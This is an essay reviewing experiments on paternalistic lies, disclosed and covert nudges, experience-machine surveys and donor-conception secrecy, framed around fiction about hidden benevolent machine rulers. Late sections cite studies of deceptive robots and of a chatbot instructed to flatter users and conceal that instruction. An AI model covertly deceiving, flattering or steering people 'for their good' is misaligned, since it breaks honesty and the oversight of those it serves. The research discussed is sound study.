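To create a paternalistic lie, the researchers chose two prizes that people found about equally attractive. In the first experiment, one was an even chance of winning $1 and the other a one-in-four chance of $2.25. A Sender who lied to steer the Receiver to the safer bet might have meant well, but was guessing about the Receiver's taste for risk. For half the participants, the researchers swapped the prizes, so the lie led to the riskier bet. To create an unequivocal lie, they made both prizes tickets to the same lottery, and the lie got the Receiver two tickets instead of one.

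The 192 participants rated the Sender's moral character from 1 to 7. When the lie brought a second ticket, liars scored 4.54 and honest Senders 3.99, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the lie brought only a different bet, liars scored 3.62 and honest Senders 4.94. The same thing happened with other pairs of prizes:

| The two prizes | Honest Sender | Lying Sender |
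|---|---|---|
| A safer bet or a riskier one | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A $25 gift card for McDonald's or for Whole Foods | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| $10 today or $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |
| $17.50 today or $30 in three months | 5.28 | 4.52 |

The effect of a second ticket was less reliable. In the third experiment it left people happier with the liar's behaviour, but they did not rate the liar's character significantly higher than an honest Sender's. A clear benefit seems to make people excuse a lie more reliably than it makes them think better of the liar.

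The game may exaggerate resentment. A Sender choosing between two equally good prizes has little reason to lie, so a Receiver may reasonably suspect the Sender's motives, whereas a ruler that has ended hunger would have a better excuse. In a pilot test with real people as Senders, most of the 44 who lied said they had chosen what they thought was best for the Receiver, but Receivers in the main experiments had no way of knowing the Senders' motives.

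### Suspicion more than wounded freedom

In the third experiment, the team also asked why people disliked the liars. Compared with people told the truth, those told a paternalistic lie believed less strongly that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them (down 1.85 points on a seven-point scale). They agreed more strongly that the Sender had violated their autonomy (up 1.00) and had guessed wrongly which prize they wanted (up 1.33). The second-ticket lie had none of these effects, and it made people more confident of the Sender's good intentions.

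The researchers then estimated how much of the fall in the liar's moral rating each belief explained. Doubt about the Sender's intentions accounted for 0.6 to 1.1 points, the violation of autonomy for 0.1 to 0.3, and the wrong guess for 0.05 to 0.2. The exact shares are unreliable because the estimates rest on correlations between answers and the researchers measured each belief with only one question. But doubt about the Sender's intentions had a much larger share than the other two beliefs in every estimate.

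Lupoli and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of reactance, and the third belief supports that interpretation. They had swapped the prizes around, and people called either prize the wrong one simply because it came with a lie. Still, most of the damage came from people not believing that the liar was kind.

Writers of these stories usually settle in advance whether the ruler is benevolent, as Asimov did with the First Law. Someone who found a real control room might turn on the manager only because they doubted the manager's benevolence, even if they would not object to a truly benevolent one.

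### The right prize by the wrong route

To check whether people complained only because they had missed the prize they wanted, the team asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months, and 71 per cent chose the $30. When they later came to the laboratory, the Sender's message alone determined which prize they could win.

People who were told the truth rated their satisfaction with the prize at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for those who were lied to. The drop was about the same whether or not they got the prize they preferred. Their aversion to the lie therefore affected how they felt about the prize as well as the liar, even when the liar had guessed their preference correctly. A further experiment with more than twice as many people gave the same result.

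But the prize mattered more than the lie. People who got their preferred prize averaged 5.70, against 4.33 for the rest. Those who got their preferred prize through a lie were, if anything, happier than those who got the other prize honestly (5.30 against 4.75, again just short of significance). So a person can think badly of the liar, enjoy the prize a little less, and still prefer it to getting the other prize honestly. The surveyor who is furious about the concealment but votes to keep the manager would fit these results better than one who smashes the control room.

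### Meaning well and saying so

Fictional rulers who get caught tend to explain themselves, as Dick's Old Man does with his map. In the fifth experiment, with 528 people, half the Senders attached a note to their report of the coin flip: "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The note raised the liars' average moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74, still well below the honest Senders' average of 5.28, and did not improve the mood of the people they had deceived.

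The note did not reduce punishment either. Each Sender was supposedly entered in a lottery for a $10 bonus, and Receivers could take away as much of it as they liked, with no gain to themselves. With or without the note, they took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest Senders. The amounts varied so widely that many people probably took nothing while a few took most of the bonus. This is the closest any of the experiments came to revolt, and it seems to have come mostly from an angry minority.

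The Receivers got the note before they knew about the lie, so it was not quite an excuse. In the sixth experiment, the excuse came after the lie was known. The team asked 388 people to imagine several lies, including one from a friend who recommends a restaurant's salad as her favourite dish when she prefers the double cheeseburger. People judged the liars more kindly if the two sides had already discussed what the hearer wanted (4.54 against 3.99). If they hadn't, explaining the good intention raised the rating only from 3.89 to 4.08, a borderline difference. In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine attributes this to people not believing what these liars told them.

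In the last experiment, 206 participants read about people in authority who lied. For half the participants, the researchers borrowed a device from fiction, an all-knowing narrator, who added that the liar sincerely meant well. One liar was a local official who told a public meeting there was no security threat, despite substantial evidence of one. The narrator's assurance raised the official's moral rating from 3.27 to 3.65, still below the middle of the scale. Across all the scenarios, agreement that the liar was trying to do what was best rose only from 4.18 to 4.68. Many readers seem to have doubted the official even when the narrator vouched for him.

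### Lies that raised trust

Some earlier experiments by Levine seem to point the other way. In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) had 196 people judge a player who could either tell the truth, earning $2 and leaving a partner with nothing, or lie, earning $1.75 and leaving the partner with $1. Participants gave the liar a moral rating of 5.03 and the truth-teller 4.30. They rated the liar much lower on honesty but cared more about the liar's kindness.

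The next year, *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) studied people who had themselves been told the same kind of lie. The participants then played a trust game, in which they could pass money to the other player in the hope of getting some of it back. They trusted partners who had lied to help them more than partners who had told a selfish truth. When the researchers separated lying from motive, only the partner's motive affected how much money people passed.

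These results are compatible with the resentment in the coin game because the generous liars didn't have to guess what their partners wanted. Anyone prefers a dollar to nothing, so the benefit of the lie also proved the liar's intentions. The second-ticket lie worked in the same way. When there is no obvious benefit, people have only the lie to judge by. The experiments also compared liars with different kinds of honest people, since Levine and Schweitzer's truth-teller was selfish, whereas an honest Sender in the coin game had nothing to gain. Jensen, Levine and colleagues note in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* that in another of the 2014 experiments, players who helped their partner by telling the truth got the highest rating, 5.59, compared with 4.80 for helpful liars.

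In these experiments, a lie counts as an unequivocal benefit only if it brings a better result than honesty would have. Nearly everyone prefers peace to war, but the secrecy of Asimov's Machines would meet this standard only if they couldn't have kept the peace openly. Calvin believes they couldn't have, but she is guessing too. A ruler of billions also cannot give everyone the equivalent of a second ticket; Vrasayana, for example, lost his iodine plant.

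Levine and Schweitzer also found that prosocial lies reduced trust in another game, where players had to decide whether to rely on someone's statement or verify it. Their trust game had not detected this harm. People can believe that someone wishes them well and still not believe what that person says. A benevolent ruler might therefore survive exposure, but with everyone now checking its figures.

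### When the truth is no use

Levine's later paper *Community standards of deception* (2022) examines when people think lying is right. They mostly approve when it prevents what Levine calls unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt now and be of little use later. In one experiment that Jensen and colleagues summarize, two thirds of observers thought lying was more ethical than telling the truth in such cases. When the truth was useful or painless, 81 to 94 per cent favoured telling it.

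Chicago Booth describes a scenario in which a manager must soon lay off an employee, who drops in on a Friday to ask about a reorganization. Just under 23 per cent of participants thought it acceptable to lie. When they learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52 per cent did. People who imagined being deceived largely agreed with those who imagined telling the lie. One participant would rather be told that a beloved dog had died peacefully in its sleep than that a careless driver had killed it.

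By this standard a hidden ruler usually has no right to keep its secret, because people can use the truth to vote, leave, or ask for something different. The exception is a ruler nobody can resist, since majorities also accepted lies about things the hearer could not control. That would cover the Overlords' silence about the children once the change had begun, but not their silence in the years when adults could still have decided against having children. The exception is uncomfortable because a ruler could gain the right to lie just by making itself unstoppable.

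People also judge a habit of lying differently from a single lie. Jensen and colleagues asked 199 people about a coworker in an ill-fitting suit who is about to give a presentation and wants to know how the suit looks. If the coworker has nothing else to wear, a slight majority thought a lie was the ethical answer. But when participants didn't know whether there was another suit, 58 per cent said the most ethical course was simply to tell the truth, and only 29 per cent said to find out first. In a second experiment, 240 people rated players as less moral, and relied less on their advice, if the players checked whether honesty would do harm before deciding whether to be honest.

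The researchers' explanation is that someone who stops to ask whether a lie would be kind is open to lying in general, and may end up telling a harmful one. A covert benevolent ruler asks that question all the time, so people who would forgive each lie separately could still object to living under such a ruler.

### Lies for other people

Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, extended this work with 886 participants, who considered how to respond to two cooks after a terrible meal. According to Nautilus, one cook, Kate, learns from criticism, while the other, Amy, finds it crushing. Participants thought it more moral to lie to Amy than to tell her the truth. But 70 per cent said they would want the honest evaluator to judge their own cooking. They were more willing to choose a kind liar for somebody vulnerable.

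A benevolent ruler thinks in roughly this way and sees everyone else as Amy. This also suggests why observers' approval poorly predicts how deceived people will feel, although Levine found that the two groups mostly agreed when the truth was painful and useless. Nautilus reasonably suggests that people who all see themselves as Kate may be flattering themselves.

That doubt applies to every study that asks people to imagine a lie, including the sixth and seventh in the Lupoli series. Their participants reacted to very short stories and reported what they supposed they would feel. A novelist makes the same kind of guess when describing a character's anger.

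The coin game avoids this problem because its participants really had been misled, but the stakes were trivial. A stranger told them one lie about a few dollars, and they learned the truth almost immediately. Most of them would never collect the money, because the researchers paid only one randomly chosen participant. They had no years of good treatment to weigh against the lie, which may have made them harsher than a ruler's subjects would be, but they also hadn't based any part of their lives on it, which may have made them milder. People who discover as adults that they were adopted have far more at stake.

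The measures are just as modest. A fall from 5.26 to 3.50 on a scale of moral character moves a liar from fairly good to slightly below the middle. This shows disapproval, but nobody in the game could overthrow the Sender or keep one in office. Resentment of this size could lead to a revolt, grudging acceptance or no action.

### When the deceiver is a machine

The liars in all the studies above were people, or participants thought they were. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read about one deceptive robot and rate their approval from −100 to 100. In one story, a home-care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon. Approval averaged 22.7, although readers disagreed widely. Approval averaged −74.6 for a cleaning robot that secretly films the guest in a rented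 house.

Covert rule is more like the case of the cleaner, because people don't know what the machine really does. The comparison is imperfect, since the story gave no benevolent reason for the filming. Some readers supplied one, such as protection against burglars, but more said nothing could justify the filming. Most also blamed somebody besides the robot, usually the owner of the house. People who discovered a hidden machine in charge might likewise blame whoever owned it, and their anger at that person would be weak evidence of how they felt about machines.

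The people who approved of Maria's robot were not in her position. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, which draws on interviews about technology in elder care, quotes an older person on the idea of a robot called Pepper speaking in a relative's voice: "That would deceive me, I don't want that." One remark is weak evidence, but it fits the preference for honesty towards oneself that Cantarero and Białek found.

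People who learn that a machine might lie can also trust it less when it tells the truth. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studies displays that automated vehicles use to signal to other road users. These displays could mislead people to make an encounter safer or smoother. The researchers warned one group of participants that the display might deceive them. That group trusted the display less than an uninformed group did, whether or not it had deceived them.

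However, people who come to trust a machine less may still do what it suggests. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to treat whatever a user had done in a personal matter as reasonable and justified, and not to reveal those instructions. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but it influenced them just as much. The parallel with the fiction is imperfect, since flattery is a doubtful kind of benevolence and a label is a much gentler exposure than opening the door of a control room.

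## Experiments on learning that one's choices or world were arranged

A hidden ruler arranges the circumstances in which people make all their choices, and may never need to lie. Philosophers have asked people to imagine learning that someone had arranged their whole world, and psychologists have steered people's choices and then told them so. About half the people who imagine discovering that they live in a pleasant simulation say they would leave it, while people who learn that someone steered one of their choices mostly go on choosing much as before. These results fit neither stories in which everyone rebels nor stories in which everyone is grateful.

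### Mr Smith at the door

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and thought this showed they cared about more than pleasure. Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the offer to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

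De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, came much closer to an exposure scene by having participants imagine learning that they were already inside the machine, rather than deciding whether to enter it. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story they read. A man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door and introduces himself as Mr Smith. He tells you that neurophysiologists mistakenly plugged your brain into an experience machine meant for someone else, and he apologizes. He says that everything you remember came from a program designed to please you, and that even the dull parts, such as queueing for concert tickets, were there to prepare a greater pleasure. You can return to your real life or stay connected, in which case he will remove your memory of the conversation.

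Ed Fletcher, in Dick's "Adjustment Team", promised anything to stop the managers from altering his mind. Mr Smith offers the alteration as a courtesy.

De Brigard gave the story to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Some were told nothing about their life outside the machine, and 54 per cent of them chose reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Others read that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and only 13 per cent chose to return. The rest read that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half of them chose to stay in the machine.

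Weijers (2018) points out in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version had only 24 readers. Of the 24 in each group, 13 students chose the unknown life, 12 chose Monaco and 3 chose prison. The prison result clearly differs from the other two, but Monaco and the unknown life are only one student apart, and in groups of this size a figure near 50 per cent could easily be off by 20 points.

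De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual. Behavioural economists call this status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current situation because the losses from leaving it seem larger than the gains. His best evidence is the Monaco group, in which half the students turned down a life that was both real and very wealthy. In another experiment, he warned readers that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

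Writers on the subject sometimes make the effect look bigger than it was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13 per cent figure for the reversed story, without adding that reality in that version meant prison. It is fairer to compare the 84 per cent who preferred reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's offer with the 54 per cent who preferred it when Mr Smith told them nothing about their real lives. The drop is still large, though the two figures come from different groups of students.

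Half of De Brigard's students chose to leave the machine, which could count as a revolt. But leaving was very easy, because the management had confessed, apologized and offered to let them out. The original deception was also an accident, so the students who left needn't have been angry at anyone. Those who stayed when leaving was so easy would presumably not have fought their way out, although a deliberate deceiver might have provoked some of them into it.

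### Friends, happiness and habit

People might have reasons other than inertia to stay in De Brigard's machine. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that anyone who leaves loses everybody they know. Those people may be simulated, but the person leaving has loved them for years.

Weijers later tested how much this matters by asking people about an offer of a permanent place in a machine. Of 140 American adults, 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so contact with them was over either way. In that group, 68 per cent would accept. Attachment to particular people, which also motivated the congressman in *The Adjustment Bureau*, therefore probably explains a good part of what looked like status quo bias in De Brigard's results.

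Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more inclined to accept the machine. He acknowledged that he had checked many traits in search of any correlation, so this one may be a coincidence. But people's view of an arranged world could plausibly depend on how well their own lives are going.

Happiness also mattered a great deal. Weijers (2013) described a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he spent half his life in a machine, switching between it and real life without noticing, and that nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. According to Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 per cent of 82 people thought Boris should choose the machine.

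Rowland changed the story so that Boris had been equally happy in both halves of his life and would be equally happy whichever he chose. Of 81 people, 73 now recommended reality. Rowland suggests that people think contact with reality is good for them but that a large enough difference in pleasure outweighs it. This explanation would also account for why so few of De Brigard's students chose prison.

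The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 would have chosen that option. A smaller problem remains, which is that Boris's advisers would have given the same answers whether they cared passionately about reality or only used it to break a tie.

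In stories about covert benevolent rule, people would seldom be equally happy without it. If people judged fictional rulers as they judged Boris's choices, about half would accept a ruler who had made them much happier, and nearly all would reject one who had made no difference to their happiness.

But they would be judging for themselves, not for a stranger like Boris. When Weijers changed a story so that people were advising somebody else, support for the machine rose by 12 points. Removing status quo bias added another 12, and removing other distractions in Nozick's original added 16. So people recommend a comfortable illusion to others somewhat more readily than they choose it for themselves, as Cantarero and Białek found with kind lies.

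A simulation is also a much more drastic arrangement than most fictional rulers impose. Underhill's town and Byerley's economy are real, even if somebody else runs them. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasurable experiences, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia suggests that people minded the pill less partly because they would still perceive the real world. Someone who would flee a fake world might therefore tolerate a managed one, although the study asked about a pill people would take knowingly, not one given to them in secret.

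All of these people were only imagining the choice, and Smith thought this made the surveys worthless, because a person filling in a form cannot feel what someone facing the real decision would feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm people are better judges of what makes a life go well. That is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about whether reality is valuable, but Smith's objection still holds for what people would do if the choice were real.

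In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) gives risk aversion, alongside status quo bias, as a reason for refusing Nozick's machine. He also discusses real users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment there. These users knew the world was artificial when they chose to spend time in it, so they never had to learn this from a stranger.

### Learning about a nudge afterwards

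A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people toward one without forbidding the others. The most studied kind is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *Nudges and hard choices* describes research by Halpern and colleagues in which defaults strongly affected the treatment choices of seriously ill patients.

The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, people who find out about a default should undo its effect. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* with more than 750 volunteers, alumni of Carnegie Mellon University or readers of the New York Times, whose average age was about 50. Each filled in an imaginary advance directive, a document recording which treatments a patient wants if they become too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked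 answers for five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, favouring longer life for some people and comfort for others. Participants could change these answers.

Some participants read about the ticked answers before they began, and others only after finishing. Then everyone filled in a blank form. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When people chose | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked |
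|---|---|---|
| Before they knew about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| Again on a blank form, after learning about it | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| On the ticked form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% |

About two thirds of the default's effect remained after the disclosure, even though people now had to mark every answer themselves. People whose default had been prolonging life moved six points towards comfort, while those whose default had been comfort hardly moved. Widespread reactance should have pushed both groups away from the default the researchers had picked for them, so there is little sign of it here, although a few people could have switched in each direction without much effect on the averages.

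Nudge experiments most resemble a ruler's exposure when participants learn of the nudge afterwards. The surveyor who opens the control room also discovers the management only after living under it. People who are warned beforehand can refuse or be on their guard, and those who carry on have arguably agreed to be steered. People who find out later had no such chance. They may already have made other decisions based on the choice, and they can resent not being told as well as being steered.

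Loewenstein and colleagues reproduced that order of events but little else about exposure. The delay was short, and no doctor was going to act on the form. Participants also learned that they were in one of two groups and that the other group had the opposite answers ticked. Nobody had decided what was best for them, so they had no benevolent manager to thank or resent.

The default also didn't change people's overall goal. More than three quarters preferred comfort, whichever answers the researchers had ticked in advance. A manager could apparently steer these people's choices about dialysis but not what they wanted from their last days. This may be true only of educated volunteers thinking about a distant event, because defaults did shift overall goals among the real patients in the earlier research.

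Loewenstein and colleagues were unsure why the effect lasted. The ticked answers may have led people to think of reasons for choosing them, which people then kept. Or people may have been too lazy to reconsider, or wanted to look consistent. Only those who had come to believe the reasons really accepted the choice, and even they had thought of those reasons because of the default.

### Real choices, with a warning

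Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, studied choices with real consequences, but the people who were told about the default learned of it before choosing. The researchers offered free hot chocolate to 210 adults at an American university. Some got whipped cream unless they declined it, and others got it only if they asked. Without a sign explaining the default, everybody in the first group got cream, compared with 6 per cent of the second. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent.

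They got the same result when money was involved. They paid 429 online workers to fill in surveys, and either ticked the boxes for ten extra surveys in advance or left them empty. Workers completed an average of 9.6 surveys when the boxes began ticked and 7.0 when they began empty. Telling workers beforehand what the ticks were meant to do made no reliable difference. Disclosure also made no reliable difference when 363 students imagined joining a social network and decided how much personal information to share.

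The warnings did change what people thought of whoever had set the default. *Default choices have big impact*, in The Conversation, reports that people judged a default fairer and more ethical when the intention behind it was disclosed beforehand, and that they were more willing to deal with the person who set it again. A manager who doesn't disclose the intention may therefore lose people's goodwill even if they still comply.

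Steffel and colleagues think people went on following defaults because they didn't know how to correct for them. A default makes people think first of reasons to keep it, and even when they know this, they still don't think of the reasons that would otherwise have occurred to them. In later experiments, the team reduced the effect by asking people to say which option they preferred and why, so that they considered both options together.

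If this is right, unchanged behaviour after an exposure may be very weak evidence of consent. The surveyor could reject the manager completely and still want the job, the street and the friends it steered her towards, because she cannot find out what she would have wanted without it. An observer would probably take this for acceptance. A story about a smashed control room omits this problem, because the rebel still has their own preferences once the manager is gone.

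### What the studies add up to

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The difference disappeared among studies that also included a group with no nudge, and after some corrections for missing unfavourable results. Some of the larger effects may have come from messages that openly asked people to help the researchers.

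So the evidence counts against Bovens's suspicion that openness ruins nudges, though it doesn't show that openness makes them stronger. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the same field, also concludes that nudges don't weaken when people have a good opportunity to detect and understand them, but it reports serious limits in the methods.

Nearly nine tenths of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined concern defaults, and most of the experiments took place online with hypothetical choices or small stakes. The researchers also included only studies in which a message accompanied the nudge, so their average covers people who knew about the nudge when they chose and can't establish how people react when they find out years later.

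The same limitation affects their results on feelings. Disclosing a nudge made no clear difference to, for example, how much people felt it threatened their freedom. But people who never learn of a covert nudge cannot resent its secrecy. Comparing them with people who were honestly told about it does not show how people react when they are not told and find out anyway.

People generally prefer open steering to hidden steering. Bruns and colleagues note that solid majorities in Europe and the United States support nudges, with greater support for overt ones. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) gave different people short stories that differed only in whether a programme to improve decisions worked through conscious or unconscious thought. Respondents generally favoured conscious influence, to a degree that depended on the situation. These were attitudes towards imagined programmes, and the results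 from the hot chocolate drinkers suggest that such attitudes may have little effect on what people do next.

### Choosing against the nudge

Arad and Rubinstein (2018) asked people in three countries about imaginary government policies that steered choices without compulsion. Most accepted the policies, but a substantial share would have preferred the government just to provide information. Some refused the option the government was promoting even though they would have chosen it if left alone. They worried mainly about manipulation and about gentle steering leading to compulsion.

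People who refused an option they wanted were showing pure reactance, since their only objection was that the government supported it. They were a minority, and their choices were hypothetical. If people divided the same way in real life, a few could give up something good just because a benevolent ruler had recommended it, while most would see nothing to object to.

Reactance can also lead people to take a decision back without attacking whoever made it. On a conference poster, Chew (2023) reported that people who learned of a medical care default that differed from their own preference felt much more reactance than people with no default. They were also more interested in learning how to record their own preferences.

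A much larger reaction took place in the Netherlands after the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in autumn 2016 to make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. The bill was not yet law, and the change would not begin until 2020. But in the following month, about 40 times as many people as usual registered as non-donors, according to Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*. Refusals had also risen markedly in Virginia and Texas in the early 1990s, when those states began requiring people to state a decision about donation when applying for or renewing a driving licence.

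Krijnen and colleagues think many Dutch people saw the bill as an attempt to coerce them and opted out to rebuke the government. Some may never have wanted to donate and registered their refusal in time to make sure they wouldn't. But others had previously agreed to donate and then withdrew, which is harder to explain without reactance.

These were real decisions about people's own bodies, so they are stronger evidence than choices on an imaginary form. However, the Dutch government had hidden nothing, the surge was temporary, and a fortyfold rise in registrations doesn't establish what share of the population took part. The surge does show that a well-meant default can provoke resistance when people hear about it as a political plan, whereas Steffel's customers read about theirs on a sign beside the hot chocolate.

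Trust probably explains part of the difference. Krijnen and colleagues describe a study in which about a third of employees who kept a default pension plan did so because they took it as a recommendation. People follow recommendations only from sources they trust, and defaults from distrusted sources have failed or backfired in both laboratory and field studies. Doubts about motives also mattered most in the coin game, so an exposed ruler's influence might depend on whether people still thought it was kind.

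### The price of deciding for oneself

People who resent being managed may still not resent it enough to give up what the manager provides. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured how much people would give up for control by having participants bet money on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to control the result.

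On average, a person who expected to win $10 by relying on a partner would have settled for between $8.50 and $9.20 by relying on themselves. The money was real and nobody had deceived them, so the premium reflects a liking for control rather than anger at a lie.

Giving up 15 per cent of one's winnings for control is a small sacrifice compared with giving up what fictional rulers provide. If people valued control over their lives only as much as control over a bet, few would give up an end to war and hunger to keep it. But they may value it far more. Losing a say in where one works or whom one marries is different in kind from relying on a partner's general knowledge. Aurora Underhill, for example, would not have given up her stove, novels and sweets for a 15 per cent gain.

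The participants also knew which decision they were handing over and could refuse, whereas someone who uncovers a hidden manager learns that someone else took over their decisions years ago, on terms they were never asked to accept.

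## Real people who learned they had been deceived or managed

Some parents hide for decades that their child was adopted or conceived with a donor's sperm or egg, because they think the truth would hurt the child or the family. This is a small-scale version of covert benevolent rule. Children who find out as adults are often shocked and angry, but only a minority say they feel estranged from their parents. People who learn that a company or university has secretly steered them also get angry, and they usually complain rather than revolt.

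### A secret about one's own birth

Parents who hide donor conception have mixed motives. Jadva, Freeman and colleagues, in *The experiences of adolescents and adults conceived by sperm donation*, list reasons parents have given researchers. Some want to spare the child the distress of never being able to learn anything about the donor. Others fear that the child will reject the father, or that people will look down on him for being infertile. Clinics used to encourage the secrecy. The secret protects the people who keep it as well as the child, much as the secrecy of Asimov's Machines protected the Machines.

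Jadva and colleagues used an online questionnaire to survey 165 people conceived with donated sperm, aged 13 to 61. Thirty-two of them had learned as adults how they were conceived. The table compares the feelings they remembered having at the time with those remembered by 51 people who had learned between the ages of 4 and 11. Respondents could tick more than one feeling.

| Feeling on finding out | Learned at 4 to 11 | Learned as an adult |
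|---|---|---|
| Curious | 71% | 81% |
| Shocked | 27% | 75% |
| Confused | 37% | 69% |
| Angry | 12% | 38% |
| Relieved | 6% | 38% |
| Accepting | 31% | 19% |
| Angry at their mother for lying | 12% | 47% |
| Appreciated their mother's honesty | 18% | 41% |
| Estranged from their mother | 12% | 19% |

Nearly half of those who learned as adults were angry at their mother for lying, and almost as many appreciated her honesty. Some may have felt both. Six of the 32 felt estranged from her, and four said they loved her more.

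Only one of the 32 was angry at their father for lying, and 11 felt sympathy for him, although some mothers had kept the secret because the father made them promise to. Jadva and colleagues suggest that the mothers had told the lies themselves, or had missed more chances to tell the truth, and that children talk to their mothers more about such things. Readers of the robot stories that Rosero and colleagues tested mostly blamed the person behind the machine, but these children were angrier with their mothers, who had spoken to them, than with their fathers, who may have wanted the secret. About a third felt betrayed by their mother, and about a third by their father.

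The anger lasted longer than the shock. Of the 32 donor-conceived people, 24 felt shocked when they found out, but only 4 still did when they filled in the questionnaire. The number who felt angry fell only from 12 to 9, while the number who felt accepting rose from 6 to 14. Only one person wished they had never found out. About half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in a pleasant simulation and forget the truth about it, but Mr Smith's offer gave them a way back to their old life that donor-conceived people do not have.

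One 18-year-old had learned the secret in adolescence from her mother, who had promised the girl's father never to tell. She had told no one that she knew. In the surveyor's town, this would count as keeping the secret. She had joined the people who hid the truth from her, but she was also hiding from her father that she knew it.

### Hearing it from a parent, or finding out

Most people in the survey had learned the truth from someone who meant to tell them, usually their mother, which helps explain why so many appreciated her honesty. The fictional characters who find out seldom get a confession. Ed Fletcher walks in on the managers at work, and Susan Calvin has to work out what the Machines are doing.

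Accidental discoveries are fairly common. In *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a survey of donor-conceived adults in Belgium, more than half had learned that they were donor-conceived when they were 12 or older, at an average age of 26. Of this group, 17 per cent found out on their own and 19 per cent from third parties. Home DNA tests have made such discoveries more likely, because a customer can find an unknown half-sibling without looking for one.

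Interviews in *Donor conception, direct-to-consumer genetic testing, choices, and procedural justice* include two very different reactions. A woman identified as Fiona did not speak to her mother for a couple of weeks and could not look at her own face in the mirror. She felt that her whole childhood had been a lie, and wondered whether her father's parents would have loved her if they had known. Another person demanded an explanation from both parents, saw their father cry for the first time, and ended up looking after him. This person was not angry about the secret.

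Few people seem to expect a reaction like Fiona's. In *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, a study of people who might take a DNA test, most participants thought a surprise about their ancestry or relatives would not much affect their identity or family ties. They said shared history and affection mattered more than biology. They may have been right about the ties, but three quarters of the adults in Jadva's survey remembered being shocked. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people only imagine an exposure, and perhaps novelists' guesses too.

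### Who answers the survey

Jadva and colleagues recruited through the Donor Sibling Registry, a website that helps people find their donor and half-siblings. People who learned they were donor-conceived and didn't much care would have little reason to join. About a fifth of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The high level of curiosity is also unsurprising among people who are looking for relatives.

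The younger participants may have been unusually contented, because those aged 13 to 17 could answer only if a parent agreed, and a parent at ease with the subject is more likely to agree. The survey may therefore exaggerate how much better it is to learn early. Family type also differed with the age at which people learned. All 32 people who learned as adults had grown up with a mother and a father, while single mothers and lesbian couples, who have to explain why there is no father, mostly told their children young.

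*A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) avoided much of this problem by starting to follow families when the children were about a year old, before any child could have reacted to the news. When the children were 20, the study still included 65 families who had used donated sperm, donated eggs or a surrogate mother. Of these, 37 had told the child by age seven, 11 had done so later, and 17 still had not.

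Compared with mothers who told later, mothers who had told their child about the child's biological origins by age 7 had fewer and milder quarrels with the child at 20, and settled those quarrels better. The difference was large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The mothers who told early were also less anxious and depressed, perhaps because they no longer had to keep a secret. *The role of age of disclosure of biological origins* reports a similar pattern in the same families six years earlier. When the children were 14, relationships were warmer and there was less conflict where parents had told the child before 7, but there was no difference between children told by 3 and those told at 4 to 6.

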